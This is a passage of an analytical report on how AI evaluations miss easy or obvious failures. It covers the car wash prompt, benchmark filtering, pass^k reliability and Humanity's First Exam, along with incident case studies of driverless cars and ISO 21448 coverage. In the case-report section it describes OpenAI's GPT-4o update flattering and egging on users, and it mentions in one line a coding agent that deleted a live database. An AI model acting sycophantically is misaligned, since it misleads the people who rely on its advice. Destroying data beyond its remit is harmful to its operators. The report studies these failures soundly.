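Listing conditions had better results on HOB than on CORE-100, at least for GPT-5.4. The share of HOB prompts the model answered correctly all ten times rose by 9 points, with gains both when the constraint applied and when it didn't. Li and colleagues can't say why the results differ. Part of the reason may be that HOB allows free answers, while CORE-100 offers only two options. Llama 4 Scout's overall HOB score also rose, but its score on the questions with a constraint fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

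Wu and colleagues report that warnings to check feasibility substantially improved the SaliTrap scores of both models they tried. They did not include matching tasks that are possible, so they could not check whether the warnings also make a model doubt a user who wants to fill a petrol car at a petrol station.

### Thinking modes and newer models

How a model is run matters too. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, says in the company's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think it* that the failures typically come from small models or ones with "thinking" switched off. Results from consumer apps partly support this. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, published by chorrocks in May 2026, reports 51 new runs of a version with the car wash 100 feet away, 21 of which failed outright. Every GPT model failed with thinking off, and all except GPT-5.4 passed with it on. But Qwen3.6-Plus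 failed in every mode, and Mistral's new default model did worse than the one it replaced.

Each app setting got only one run, so some of these differences may be luck. One comparison also changed both the app and the prompt. GPT-5.2 without thinking failed in OpenAI's app and passed in Microsoft Copilot, but the Copilot prompt included an instruction for the model to use only its own reasoning.

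Newer models may also have seen the question. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, says that the viral examples no longer work because models have learned them. The May failures show that this was not true of every model, but some have clearly seen the question. In a later poll by Opper, one answer favouring the car cited the published test and named models that pass it. Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* used a reworded version with a five-minute walk, and GPT-5.4 recommended walking while three other models did not. Passing the original version is now weak evidence that a model can answer similar questions.

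The models released in autumn 2026 seem to have no published results on the car wash test, HOB, CORE-100 or SaliTrap. The nearest evidence comes from SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test of more than 200 questions about everyday reasoning, some of them with a catch. The best score was 76.4% in November 2025 and, according to Doroshenko, 81.9% by June 2026. Tabbit lists 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro.

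The human baseline on SimpleBench is 83.7%, but it comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. With 225 answers, the margin of error is at least five points either way, so the best models are roughly level with people and may be ahead. The overall score does not show how many of the models' remaining errors involve hidden constraints. A model that had learned to expect a catch might also do well without being able to tell which questions have one.

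The July results on CORE-100 are therefore still the best guide to how much of the failure remains. The five strongest models missed at most 4% of the constraints, about the same as the human raters, and were unnecessarily cautious 12% to 19% of the time, against about 10% for the raters. Other models did much worse. The ten models on average chose driving only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car. The autumn models probably do better, but nobody will know whether they have learned when the car has to be there, or just to recommend driving, until someone tests them with paired questions.

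## Repeated tests of easy tasks

In the car wash test, 15 of 53 models recommended driving in some runs and walking in others. Anyone who asked one of these models only once could have concluded either that it answers the question correctly or that it doesn't. Many AI benchmarks are badly suited to finding this kind of failure because their designers remove easy questions and report scores that don't measure consistency.

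### How benchmarks lose their easy questions

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores can no longer distinguish the best models. Nearly half of the 60 language model benchmarks it examined were saturated, and older ones were more likely to be. Researchers often respond to saturation by building a harder test.

Models with similar scores on a saturated benchmark can still differ in ways that matter to users. On a test of 1,000 questions, scores of 99.0% and 99.5% are too close to rank two models with confidence, but the first model may fail twice as often. Akhtar and colleagues note that saturation can mean a task is solved, if the benchmark was valid. Whether 99% counts as solved depends on what the model is used for.

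*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a well-known benchmark of expert questions, explicitly filters out questions that models can already answer. Contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it, and only questions that the models failed went on to human review. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, and the public exam contains 2,500. Phan and colleagues say that the models' low scores are partly by design. In *ARCH-B* (2026), researchers generated 2,200 questions, tried them on four models, and manually reviewed the 1,013 that at most two of the models got right.

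Mercor's accounting benchmark, *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), shows how developers can drop easier tasks while building a benchmark. The team started with 599 tasks that accountants had written for simulated companies, such as reconciling a ledger with its supporting documents. Leading models did well on these tasks, so the team kept only the ten companies on whose tasks three of those models did worst, with 16 tasks for each company.

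Before applying that filter, the team removed 24 tasks with missing information, where the right response was to decline or ask for clarification. There were few of them, and running them would have required a person to reply to the model. Benchek and colleagues acknowledge that staff accountants constantly have to judge whether to ask a question or proceed on an assumption. The 24 tasks would have tested that judgment, and without them the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model would ask.

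Difficulty filters also tend to keep faulty questions. If the official answer is wrong, even a perfect model will seem to fail, so the filter treats the question as hard. This is one reason *ARCH-B* includes a manual review. Benchmarks need such checks whether or not they use a difficulty filter. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports major problems in 20.6% of 3,337 tasks from 23 benchmarks for AI agents.

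No audit seems to have counted how many benchmarks filter by difficulty. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 46.2% had at least some items selected by a fixed rule, but that rule could be based on topic or date instead of difficulty. The review covers only papers from 2018 to 2024, so it misses all three benchmarks described above. Only 16.0% of the reviewed papers addressed chance variation by using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

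A suite of capability benchmarks may test a narrower range of abilities than its labels suggest. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Capability benchmarks meant to measure different things, such as knowledge and reasoning, often ranked the models as similarly as those meant to measure the same thing.

### Counting one success or every success

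The usual headline score is pass@1, the share of questions a model gets right on one try. Some benchmarks instead report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds. Pass@k makes sense when someone can check the answers and keep a good one, as with code that has automatic tests, but it is misleading when people rely on whatever answer they get. For them the better measure is pass^k, the chance that all $k$ tries succeed.

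Testers can estimate both from a fixed number of runs. If a model gets $c$ out of $n$ runs right, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Suppose a model gets a question right in five runs out of six. Its pass@1 is 83%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the six runs include at least three successes. But only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four runs exclude the failed run, so its pass^4 is 33%.

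The choice of measure can greatly change how capable a model appears. Claude Fable 5 leads the accounting benchmark, meeting 56.4% of the grading criteria on average. But it completed 9.5% of the tasks without error on one try, 20.1% at least once in eight tries, and 1.9% in all eight.

Those tasks are difficult, so inconsistency is not very surprising. The reliability floor is how consistently a system succeeds at easy tasks across repeated runs and small changes in wording. Some benchmarks now test this directly. *NESSiE*, for example, consists of very simple tests of information and access security that any model should pass before deployment. Leading models scored below 100%, even when nobody was attacking them.

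### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026 Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), the most thorough test of the reliability floor so far. The researchers began with social media posts showing new models making elementary mistakes. From these and other sources they collected 500 pilot prompts and identified 23 basic skills, such as counting objects, sorting a list, or noticing that something never happened.

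They then wrote new questions, called seeds, that each tested one skill. A seed had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four runs. A total of 321 seeds met these conditions.

The team expanded each seed into a family by writing variants that needed the same skill. One seed shows a sentence in coloured letters and asks for the colour of the second letter in every word. A variant shows a neon sign and asks about the third letter. Every variant also had to make at least one model fail, this time out of a panel of seven. The team couldn't find four such variants for six of the seeds, which left 315 families.

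Four people then tried each seed, and the team dropped the 64 families whose seed fewer than three of them solved. An audit for ambiguous questions, wrong official answers and unfaithful variants removed another 115 families, or 46% of those that had passed the human check. This fits the suspicion that selecting for model failures also selects faulty questions. The team then dropped one variant from each remaining family, leaving 544 prompts in 136 families of four. About 58% of the prompts include an image.

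Kelly and colleagues ran each of 18 models six times on every prompt, without tools. The table shows nine of them at the highest reasoning effort tested. The last two columns give estimated results for 16 runs per family, with a model answering each of the family's four prompts four times.

| Model | Right on one try | At least one of 16 runs right | All 16 runs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
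| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The top five models average 85.8% in the last column. Small differences on one try become large ones over 16 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in the first column and 29.4 points behind in the last.

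Kelly and colleagues conclude from the middle column that models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks and mostly fail to use it consistently. This seems too generous. A model gets full credit in that column for answering one of four different questions correctly once, which doesn't show that it can answer the other three. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the last column comes from prompts that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest comes from prompts that it got right in only some runs.

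### Where the failures cluster

If each run by a top-five model had an independent 3% chance of failing, the chance of getting through a whole family would be

$$0.97^{16} \approx 0.61.$$

The observed average is much higher, at 85.8%, so the failures must cluster. Most of the clustering is within single prompts rather than across the prompts in a family, even though a model that can't read coloured letters should have trouble with all four prompts about them.

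If failures on the four prompts in a family were independent of each other, but repeated runs of the same prompt were not, the expected score would be a model's average pass^4 on single prompts, raised to the fourth power. For the top five models, this averages about 83%. Clustering of failures within prompts therefore explains the rise from 61% to 83%, and clustering within families adds only about three points. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one of the four prompts.

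When the testing budget is limited, it makes sense to write more prompt variants for the strongest models before adding repeated runs. GPT-6.2 Astra fails 2.2% of prompts on one try, and running each prompt four times would reveal a failure on only 2.5% of them. Adding the other three prompts in each family raises the share of families with a visible failure to 7.6%. Weaker models are less predictable. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, going from one run to four raises the share of prompts with a visible failure from 31% to 47%.

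Different models also tend to fail on the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with failures in 78 of 108 runs. The other three prompts in that family had 11 failures in total. The team's audit found nothing wrong with the variant, but the human raters saw only the seeds, so nobody knows whether people find it as easy as the other prompts.

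### What people got wrong

The four raters could use pen and paper but no calculator or internet. They answered the 315 candidate seed questions correctly 80.3% of the time. The designers had judged all of these questions simple, but about a fifth failed the requirement that at least three of the four raters solve them. Designers' sense of what is obvious was unreliable here, as it was for the car wash question.

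Some of the human mistakes resemble those of models. When asked about an event that never happened, three of the four raters named a real treaty. A reviewer blamed the raters for 244 of the 248 wrong answers and the questions for the other four. This count is a little hard to reconcile with the later audit, which removed 115 families, although some of the faults were in variants the raters never saw.

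The raters were right 90.8% of the time on the 136 seeds that the team kept. That figure is probably slightly too high because the team used the same answers to select those seeds, as with CORE-100. Even so, the best models scored higher on a single try than the average rater.

The raters never answered the same question repeatedly or saw the variants, so the last column of the table has no human equivalent. If people made independent errors 9.2% of the time, they would answer correctly on all 16 attempts only about 21% of the time. Their errors presumably cluster as well, so the true figure would be higher. The results show that models are inconsistent, but they don't establish that models are less consistent than people.

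People and models found different things difficult. The raters were most accurate on visual questions (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and rule-following (76%). The models scored 98% on the mathematics and rule-following seeds and 83% on the visual ones. Across 19 narrower skills, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The human figures cover all 315 candidates and the model figures cover only the final 136, so the order of the categories is more meaningful than the percentages.

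The results also give a little evidence that a question isn't safe to leave out just because every rater gets it right. All four raters solved each of 86 final seeds, and the models averaged 89% on those, compared with 93% on the 50 seeds that one rater missed. Selection may have contributed to this result, because the exam excluded questions that both people and models find easy.

### What the scores don't measure

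Humanity's First Exam tests tasks that are easy for people, but it includes only prompts that at least one model failed. Designers of harder benchmarks also drop what models can already do. A score of 85.8% therefore doesn't mean that a model will fail one in seven ordinary easy tasks under equally thorough testing. The real failure rate is presumably lower. Estimating it would require knowing how many easy questions the models always got right, or testing a random sample of everyday requests.

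Prompt selection affects some models' scores more than others. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were on the panel, and their scores for all 16 runs are only 51.7% and 43.6%. Some of the failures that got prompts into the exam were probably one-offs, but the exam also overrepresents prompts that these two models reliably fail. Of the 18 models in the main comparison, 16 came out after the team finished collecting prompts. Their scores are fairer, though these models may share weaknesses with earlier ones from the same companies.

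### Whether better models will close the gap

These findings may soon be out of date, because recent models have improved. Claude Fable 5.1 passed all 16 runs in 49.7% of families, and Fable 5.2 did so in 73.7%. GPT-6 Astra did so in 83.4% and GPT-6.2 Astra in 92.4%. None of these four models was on the selection panel.

More reasoning also helps, but mainly with text and symbols. Gemini 4 Carbon's score for mathematics and rule-following rose from 55.1% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort, while its score on visual tasks rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Across all 18 models, about 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes, which is a weakness because it was also one of the models tested. However, Gemini 4 Carbon gave the same cause in 84% of cases.

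However, new models are quickly getting better at visual tasks. Fable's score on them doubled between versions 5.1 and 5.2, from 30.5% to 62.4%, and Astra's rose from 73.9% to 90.2% between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2. The small benefit from extra reasoning therefore doesn't show that vision is a permanent barrier.

A better objection to relying on progress is that many users won't have the best model at its highest setting. GPT-6.2 Astra's score drops from 92.4% to 74.3% at low effort, and its score on mathematics and rule-following drops from 98.3% to 57.2%. Smaller models such as GPT-6 Luna do far worse. Gemini 4 Neon, however, does equally well at low effort. Because the effect varies by model, a company has to test the model and setting it will use.

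*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) found a much larger gap on visual tasks. Its benchmark, ActiveVision, has 17 kinds of task that require looking back at an image several times, such as counting the closed loops in a tangle of rope or following a path through a maze. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 10.6% of the 85 items right, and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. Three people each answered all 85 items and averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per item. Three is a very small sample, but all of them scored above 94%, so a larger sample would be unlikely to close the gap.

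The ActiveVision team designed the tasks to be difficult for a model that relies on a single description of the image. But they took five items from each program that generates a task, instead of keeping only the items that models had failed, so the scores are better estimates of how often those models fail on tasks of this kind. Few people need to count loops in a rope every day, although Zhang and colleagues argue that the same skills matter in inspecting wiring and reading medical images.

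As in Google DeepMind's tests, extra reasoning made little difference. Raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its highest setting increased the cost per item nearly a hundredfold and its accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%. Letting models write and run their own image-processing code helped more. The best of three such agents, based on Claude Fable 5, solved 50.6% of the items, averaging 14 minutes and $7.63 per item. It did well at matching shapes, which code can do by measurement, but solved only 10 of the 25 items that involved following a line or path. The agents often missed errors in their code, even when the errors were visible in an image they had just produced.

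There seem to be no ActiveVision results for models released since July. These models will probably do better than earlier ones, because newer models have improved a lot on the visual questions in Humanity's First Exam. Some of those questions are as simple as counting the coffee mugs without steam, yet even GPT-6.2 Astra passes all 16 runs in only about nine out of ten visual families.

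## Case reports from deployed systems

A wrong answer about a car wash in an experiment harms nobody, but reports of failures in real use can show whether the situations that evaluations skip cause harm. The most useful reports are accident investigations, recall filings and developers' accounts of their own mistakes, because they sometimes record what the developer had planned for or tested before the failure.

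Many famous failures have no such record. Lawyers have filed briefs that cite court cases invented by a chatbot, and in 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database. Neither failure is good evidence of a skipped test, because someone may have tested for both. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), for example, says that the company evaluated how often its models make things up, but mostly used the results to track progress and not to block a launch. The four cases below are better documented, though only one developer says outright that a test was missing.

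### A pedestrian outside a crossing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The software's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

Uber knew that people jaywalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the company trained the human operators who were supposed to take over its cars in an emergency. They practised watching for jaywalkers on a closed course, using motorised dummies as pedestrians. They also encountered real jaywalkers at work, and the fleet had driven the route of the crash about 50,000 times. Uber evidently had the equipment to test how its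 software handled a jaywalker, but neither report records whether it did.

The software predicted an object's path partly from how it had classified the object. It assumed vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, and treated unknown objects as stationary. It did not assume that pedestrians might cross the road outside a crosswalk, although it could sometimes predict this from a person's movement if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been, and the effect is visible in the log of the last six seconds.

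| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
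| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Even then the car did not brake hard. The software delayed emergency braking by one second to avoid violent stops after false alarms. It was also not designed to brake hard to soften a crash it could no longer prevent. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other.

A jaywalking test might not have caught the problem. The *Vehicle Automation Report* says the software never recognised the woman as a pedestrian because she was not at a crossing, in which case almost any jaywalker would have exposed the fault. The final report treats the misclassification as a separate problem. If that is right, the software might have passed a test in which a dummy crossed the road without a bicycle.

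The gap in the software was one of several things that had to go wrong for the crash to happen. Uber relied on the operator to handle what the software couldn't. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, but this one was looking down at a phone streaming a television show. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

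Some of Uber's changes apply to more than the Tempe crash. The new software treated jaywalking as something a pedestrian might do, which addresses one situation, but it also kept an object's position history when the classification changed, which helps with anything that moves and is hard to identify. Uber also stopped holding back the brakes, turned the Volvo's emergency braking back on, and returned to two people per car. When Uber reran the crash in simulation with the new software, it reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This result supports the fix for that crash but is little evidence of how the software handles other objects that change classification.

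### A person on the ground

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her, then dragged her forward as it tried to pull over.

Cruise's software included a subsystem that decided whether a car should stay where it was or pull over out of traffic after a collision. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, covers the software in 950 cars. It says the decision depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Fortune (2023) reports from the company's filing that, in the crash that led to the recall, the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and so tried to pull over.

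In effect, Cruise assumed that the software would correctly identify what the car had hit, and that pulling over was safe unless the software detected a reason to stay. A human driver who had just hit someone would want to know where that person was before moving. But the recall describes a design fault, so it is only indirect evidence of a gap in Cruise's tests.

According to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*, the company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened again as often as once every 10 million miles. Even at that rate, a fleet would need to drive about 30 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering one. Waiting for such a crash in road tests is impractical, but a tester who thought of the situation could put a dummy on the ground in front of a car on a closed track.

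Cruise updated the software, but General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. There is little driving experience from which to judge whether the fix would have worked in other cases, such as a cyclist caught under the side of the car.

### Stopped school buses

When a US school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, other drivers generally have to stop and stay stopped. In September 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars began driving on too early after stopping or slowing for school buses.

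NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, traces the problem to a software release dated 20 August that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software already had a feature to keep cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking a stopped bus and moved the car on.

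So Waymo had thought about school buses, and the feature had not caused this problem before. The report doesn't describe how Waymo tested the August release around school buses, so we can't tell whether the company skipped the test or ran one that missed the fault. Waymo's software had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA, but those miles came before the new release, so they were little help in finding the fault in advance.

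The fault was common enough to show up quickly once the release was in wide use. Waymo linked it to 12 citations over about seven weeks. Its fleet was driving around two million miles a week, so there was about one citation per 1.2 million miles, though police and cameras must have missed some violations. Waymo began installing a fix on 5 November and had updated all the affected cars by 17 November.

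NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The car's first response was correct, and the person who was supposed to help it made the mistake, which a test of the software alone would not have revealed. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers are not a perfect standard either.

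In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March. That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays.

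The original fix therefore addressed only one of at least two causes of the failure. Something similar may have happened on freeways. In June 2026 Waymo decided to issue a recall over how its cars behaved around construction zones, and according to NHTSA the cars began returning to freeways on 25 June with updated software. On 30 November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the company had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

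A closed lane resembles a construction zone, and driving off in front of a police officer resembles driving off in front of a school bus, though the causes may be unrelated to the earlier ones. Tests of whether a car stays stopped until the reason for stopping has gone would include buses, police officers, level crossings and funeral processions. They would have had a better chance of finding the police problem than tests that only added more buses.

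### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Professionals are not expected to behave this way. A good financial adviser, for example, would not praise a client's plan to put all their savings into a lottery syndicate. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

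OpenAI's later account, the clearest admission in any of these cases, states that no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. The company had tested the update on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and had run safety checks. Experts had talked to the model, and a small share of users had tried it. The scores were generally good and the users liked it. Some of the experts said that the model felt slightly off, but nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the scores and the users' response, a decision it now calls wrong.

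The user trial was poorly suited to finding the problem. The update had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the trial also measured things like thumbs-up ratings and which answers people preferred. A model that has learned to win approval by agreeing with people will tend to do well on these measures, so the trial probably had the same flaw as the training.

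OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Its published guidelines for model behaviour discourage sycophancy, and it was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The update added new training signals that weakened the main one, which had apparently kept sycophancy in check. Similarly, a company that moves Whisper to different software can lose the filter that dealt with silence. OpenAI adds that each change had looked beneficial on its own. Waymo's fault also came from combining an older feature with a new way of making predictions, and testing each part separately could easily have missed it.

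After the failure, OpenAI started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when the only evidence is that experts are uneasy. Acting on experts' unease might have stopped the April update without any new test. But OpenAI made this commitment a week after the failure, and it is not evidence that the new process has caught any problems.

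OpenAI also concedes that its tests will never catch everything and that real use helps to reveal problems. If so, it matters how fast a developer can respond. OpenAI began fully withdrawing its release within three days of completing it. Waymo took about six weeks from the first known school bus incident to correct its first car, though it had to find a rarer fault and check that the new software drove safely.

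### Hindsight

Almost any missing test looks obvious after a failure. Before the Tempe crash, a list of people a car might meet could have included someone in a wheelchair, a child on a scooter, two workers carrying a sheet of glass and thousands of others. The woman with the bicycle stands out now, but a tester in 2017 could not have known which entry would matter.

It is fairer to ask whether anything before the failure pointed to the situation. Uber clearly had such a warning, because it trained its own staff to expect jaywalkers. OpenAI also had good reason to test for sycophancy, because it had discussed the problem and written guidelines against it. The Waymo case is more doubtful. School buses were an obvious thing to test, but the interaction between the two parts of the software was not, and the software might have passed a quick test with one bus. Cruise is the hardest to judge,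 because the recall explains how the software worked but not which crashes its designers had considered.

Whether a situation is obvious also depends on how broadly we describe it. Few people would have predicted that a human driver would knock a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car, and that the car would hit her and then pull over. But drivers know that after hitting someone, they should find out where the person is before moving the car. Broad descriptions are easier to think of in advance, but each one takes many tests to cover.

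Requiring a written record biases this collection toward situations that somebody in the company already knew about. Uber and OpenAI each knew about the situation they skipped, and each had something else that was supposed to handle it or had been handling it. A situation nobody had thought of would leave no earlier document to find, so it would be less likely to appear here. These cases are therefore not good evidence that most skipped situations are already known to somebody in the company.

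### Crash rates and the number of reports

We can't use case reports to estimate how often evaluations leave obvious situations untested, because people write them after failures. Suppose a developer leaves 1,000 situations untested and the system handles 998 of them correctly. The public might hear about the two failures but wouldn't know how many other omissions were harmless.

The number of reports also depends on how closely systems are monitored and whether companies must disclose failures. The bus in the January incident had cameras that photograph vehicles passing its stop arm, and a district without them would probably record fewer violations even if the cars behaved the same way. US law requires manufacturers to report safety defects in vehicles, whereas OpenAI published its account voluntarily. Driving may therefore supply most of the well-documented cases simply because it has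 better records.

Crash rates instead measure how safe the cars are overall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that the company's cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't cover Uber or Cruise. If it is even roughly right, replacing human drivers with Waymo cars would have prevented many injuries, even with the school bus fault.

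A good overall rate can hide a serious fault. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault, so the violations in its recall would not appear in a crash rate. Even if a new fault doubled the number of pedestrians Waymo cars injure, the cars would still injure a sixth as many as human drivers do.

Uber's crash record before Tempe also gave little warning. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. The Uber car hit something in only two, striking a bent bollard in one and a parked car in the other, when the operator swerved to avoid oncoming traffic. None of the 37 involved a car hitting a pedestrian. With an operator ready to take over, software that couldn't anticipate jaywalkers could run for a long time without causing a crash.

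## Coverage studies from autonomous driving

Crash records build up only after cars have driven a long way, and even then a serious fault can be missing from them. Developers of automated vehicles therefore also try to describe the situations a car could meet, write tests from the description, and calculate how much of it the tests cover. These calculations sometimes reveal gaps that nobody had noticed, but they can't reveal situations that the description leaves out.

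### From a driving domain to a single test

The description begins with the operational design domain, the conditions under which an automated vehicle is designed to drive, such as dry motorways in daylight. ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), defines the term and notes that "designed" here means "specified" (ISO, 2022). The domain is therefore whatever the developer has written down, and a car limited to dry roads can still encounter rain. *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles* (Weissensteiner and Stettinger, 2024) distinguishes this domain from the target operational domain, the conditions in which the car will really drive, some of which may fall outside the design domain.

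Engineers describe situations at three main levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of the car. A logical scenario adds a range for each quantity. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) gives an example in which the car drives through a city at 20 to 60 km/h and the pedestrian crosses at 2 to 6 km/h. A concrete scenario fixes every value, say 43 km/h and 5 km/h, so that a tester can run it. If speeds are limited to whole km/h, this logical scenario contains 205 concrete ones, and varying the weather or adding a second pedestrian would create more.

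Birkemeyer and colleagues add that testers also need scenarios outside the conditions a car's developers planned for, because the car has to detect when it has left those conditions.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers cars that behave dangerously although nothing has broken. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they make the car behave dangerously.

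| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2: evaluate the risk, and change the design if it is too high |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3: show, with enough confidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable |

Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, point out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A thousand unknown scenarios that each occur once a century may matter less than one that occurs every day.

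Nobody can list the scenarios in Area 3, so the developer has to argue from statistics. The developer first sets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of hazardous events, and then sets a target for the tests that would show the car meets it, such as a certain number of hours without hazardous behaviour. If the limit is one event per million kilometres and events occur independently, a car needs to drive about three million kilometres without one to show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit.

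The count from a long drive of this kind includes hazardous events from any cause, even causes that nobody described. But if the limit were one death per 100 million kilometres, by the same calculation the cars would have to drive 300 million kilometres without a death. A software update also weakens the evidence, as it did for Waymo.

Developers can also look for unknown scenarios by varying the parameters of known ones, systematically or at random. Birkemeyer and colleagues counted 16 methods that ISO 21448 suggests for evaluating the remaining risk, but found no measure of whether a set of scenarios is complete. They reviewed 159 articles on generating scenarios and concluded that none of the existing techniques met the standard's requirements.

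Skipped situations are hard to place in the four areas. The designers may know about such a situation and consider it harmless, so they would put it in Area 1 without testing it. ISO 21448 requires an explicit evaluation of the risk from known scenarios, and assuming that everybody knows what to do would not count as one. But this requirement helps only if someone has written the scenario down.

### What pairwise testing saves

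Suppose a developer describes the domain with ten attributes, such as the weather, the type of road and the kind of road user ahead, and gives each attribute five possible values. The number of combinations is

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625.$$

At a minute each, one simulator would need more than 18 years to run them all.

Pairwise testing requires only that every value of each attribute occurs at least once with every value of each other attribute. Ten attributes with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 combinations to cover. A single test covers 45 of them, one for each pair. A standard mathematical construction covers all 1,125 in 45 tests, and another may need fewer.

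| What the tests must include | Combinations to cover | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every value of each attribute | 50 | 5 |
| Every pair of values | 1,125 | At most 45 |
| Every set of three values | 15,000 | At least 125 |
| Every full combination | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

A developer who reports 100% coverage could mean any of these rows, so the percentage is of little use without the rule behind it.

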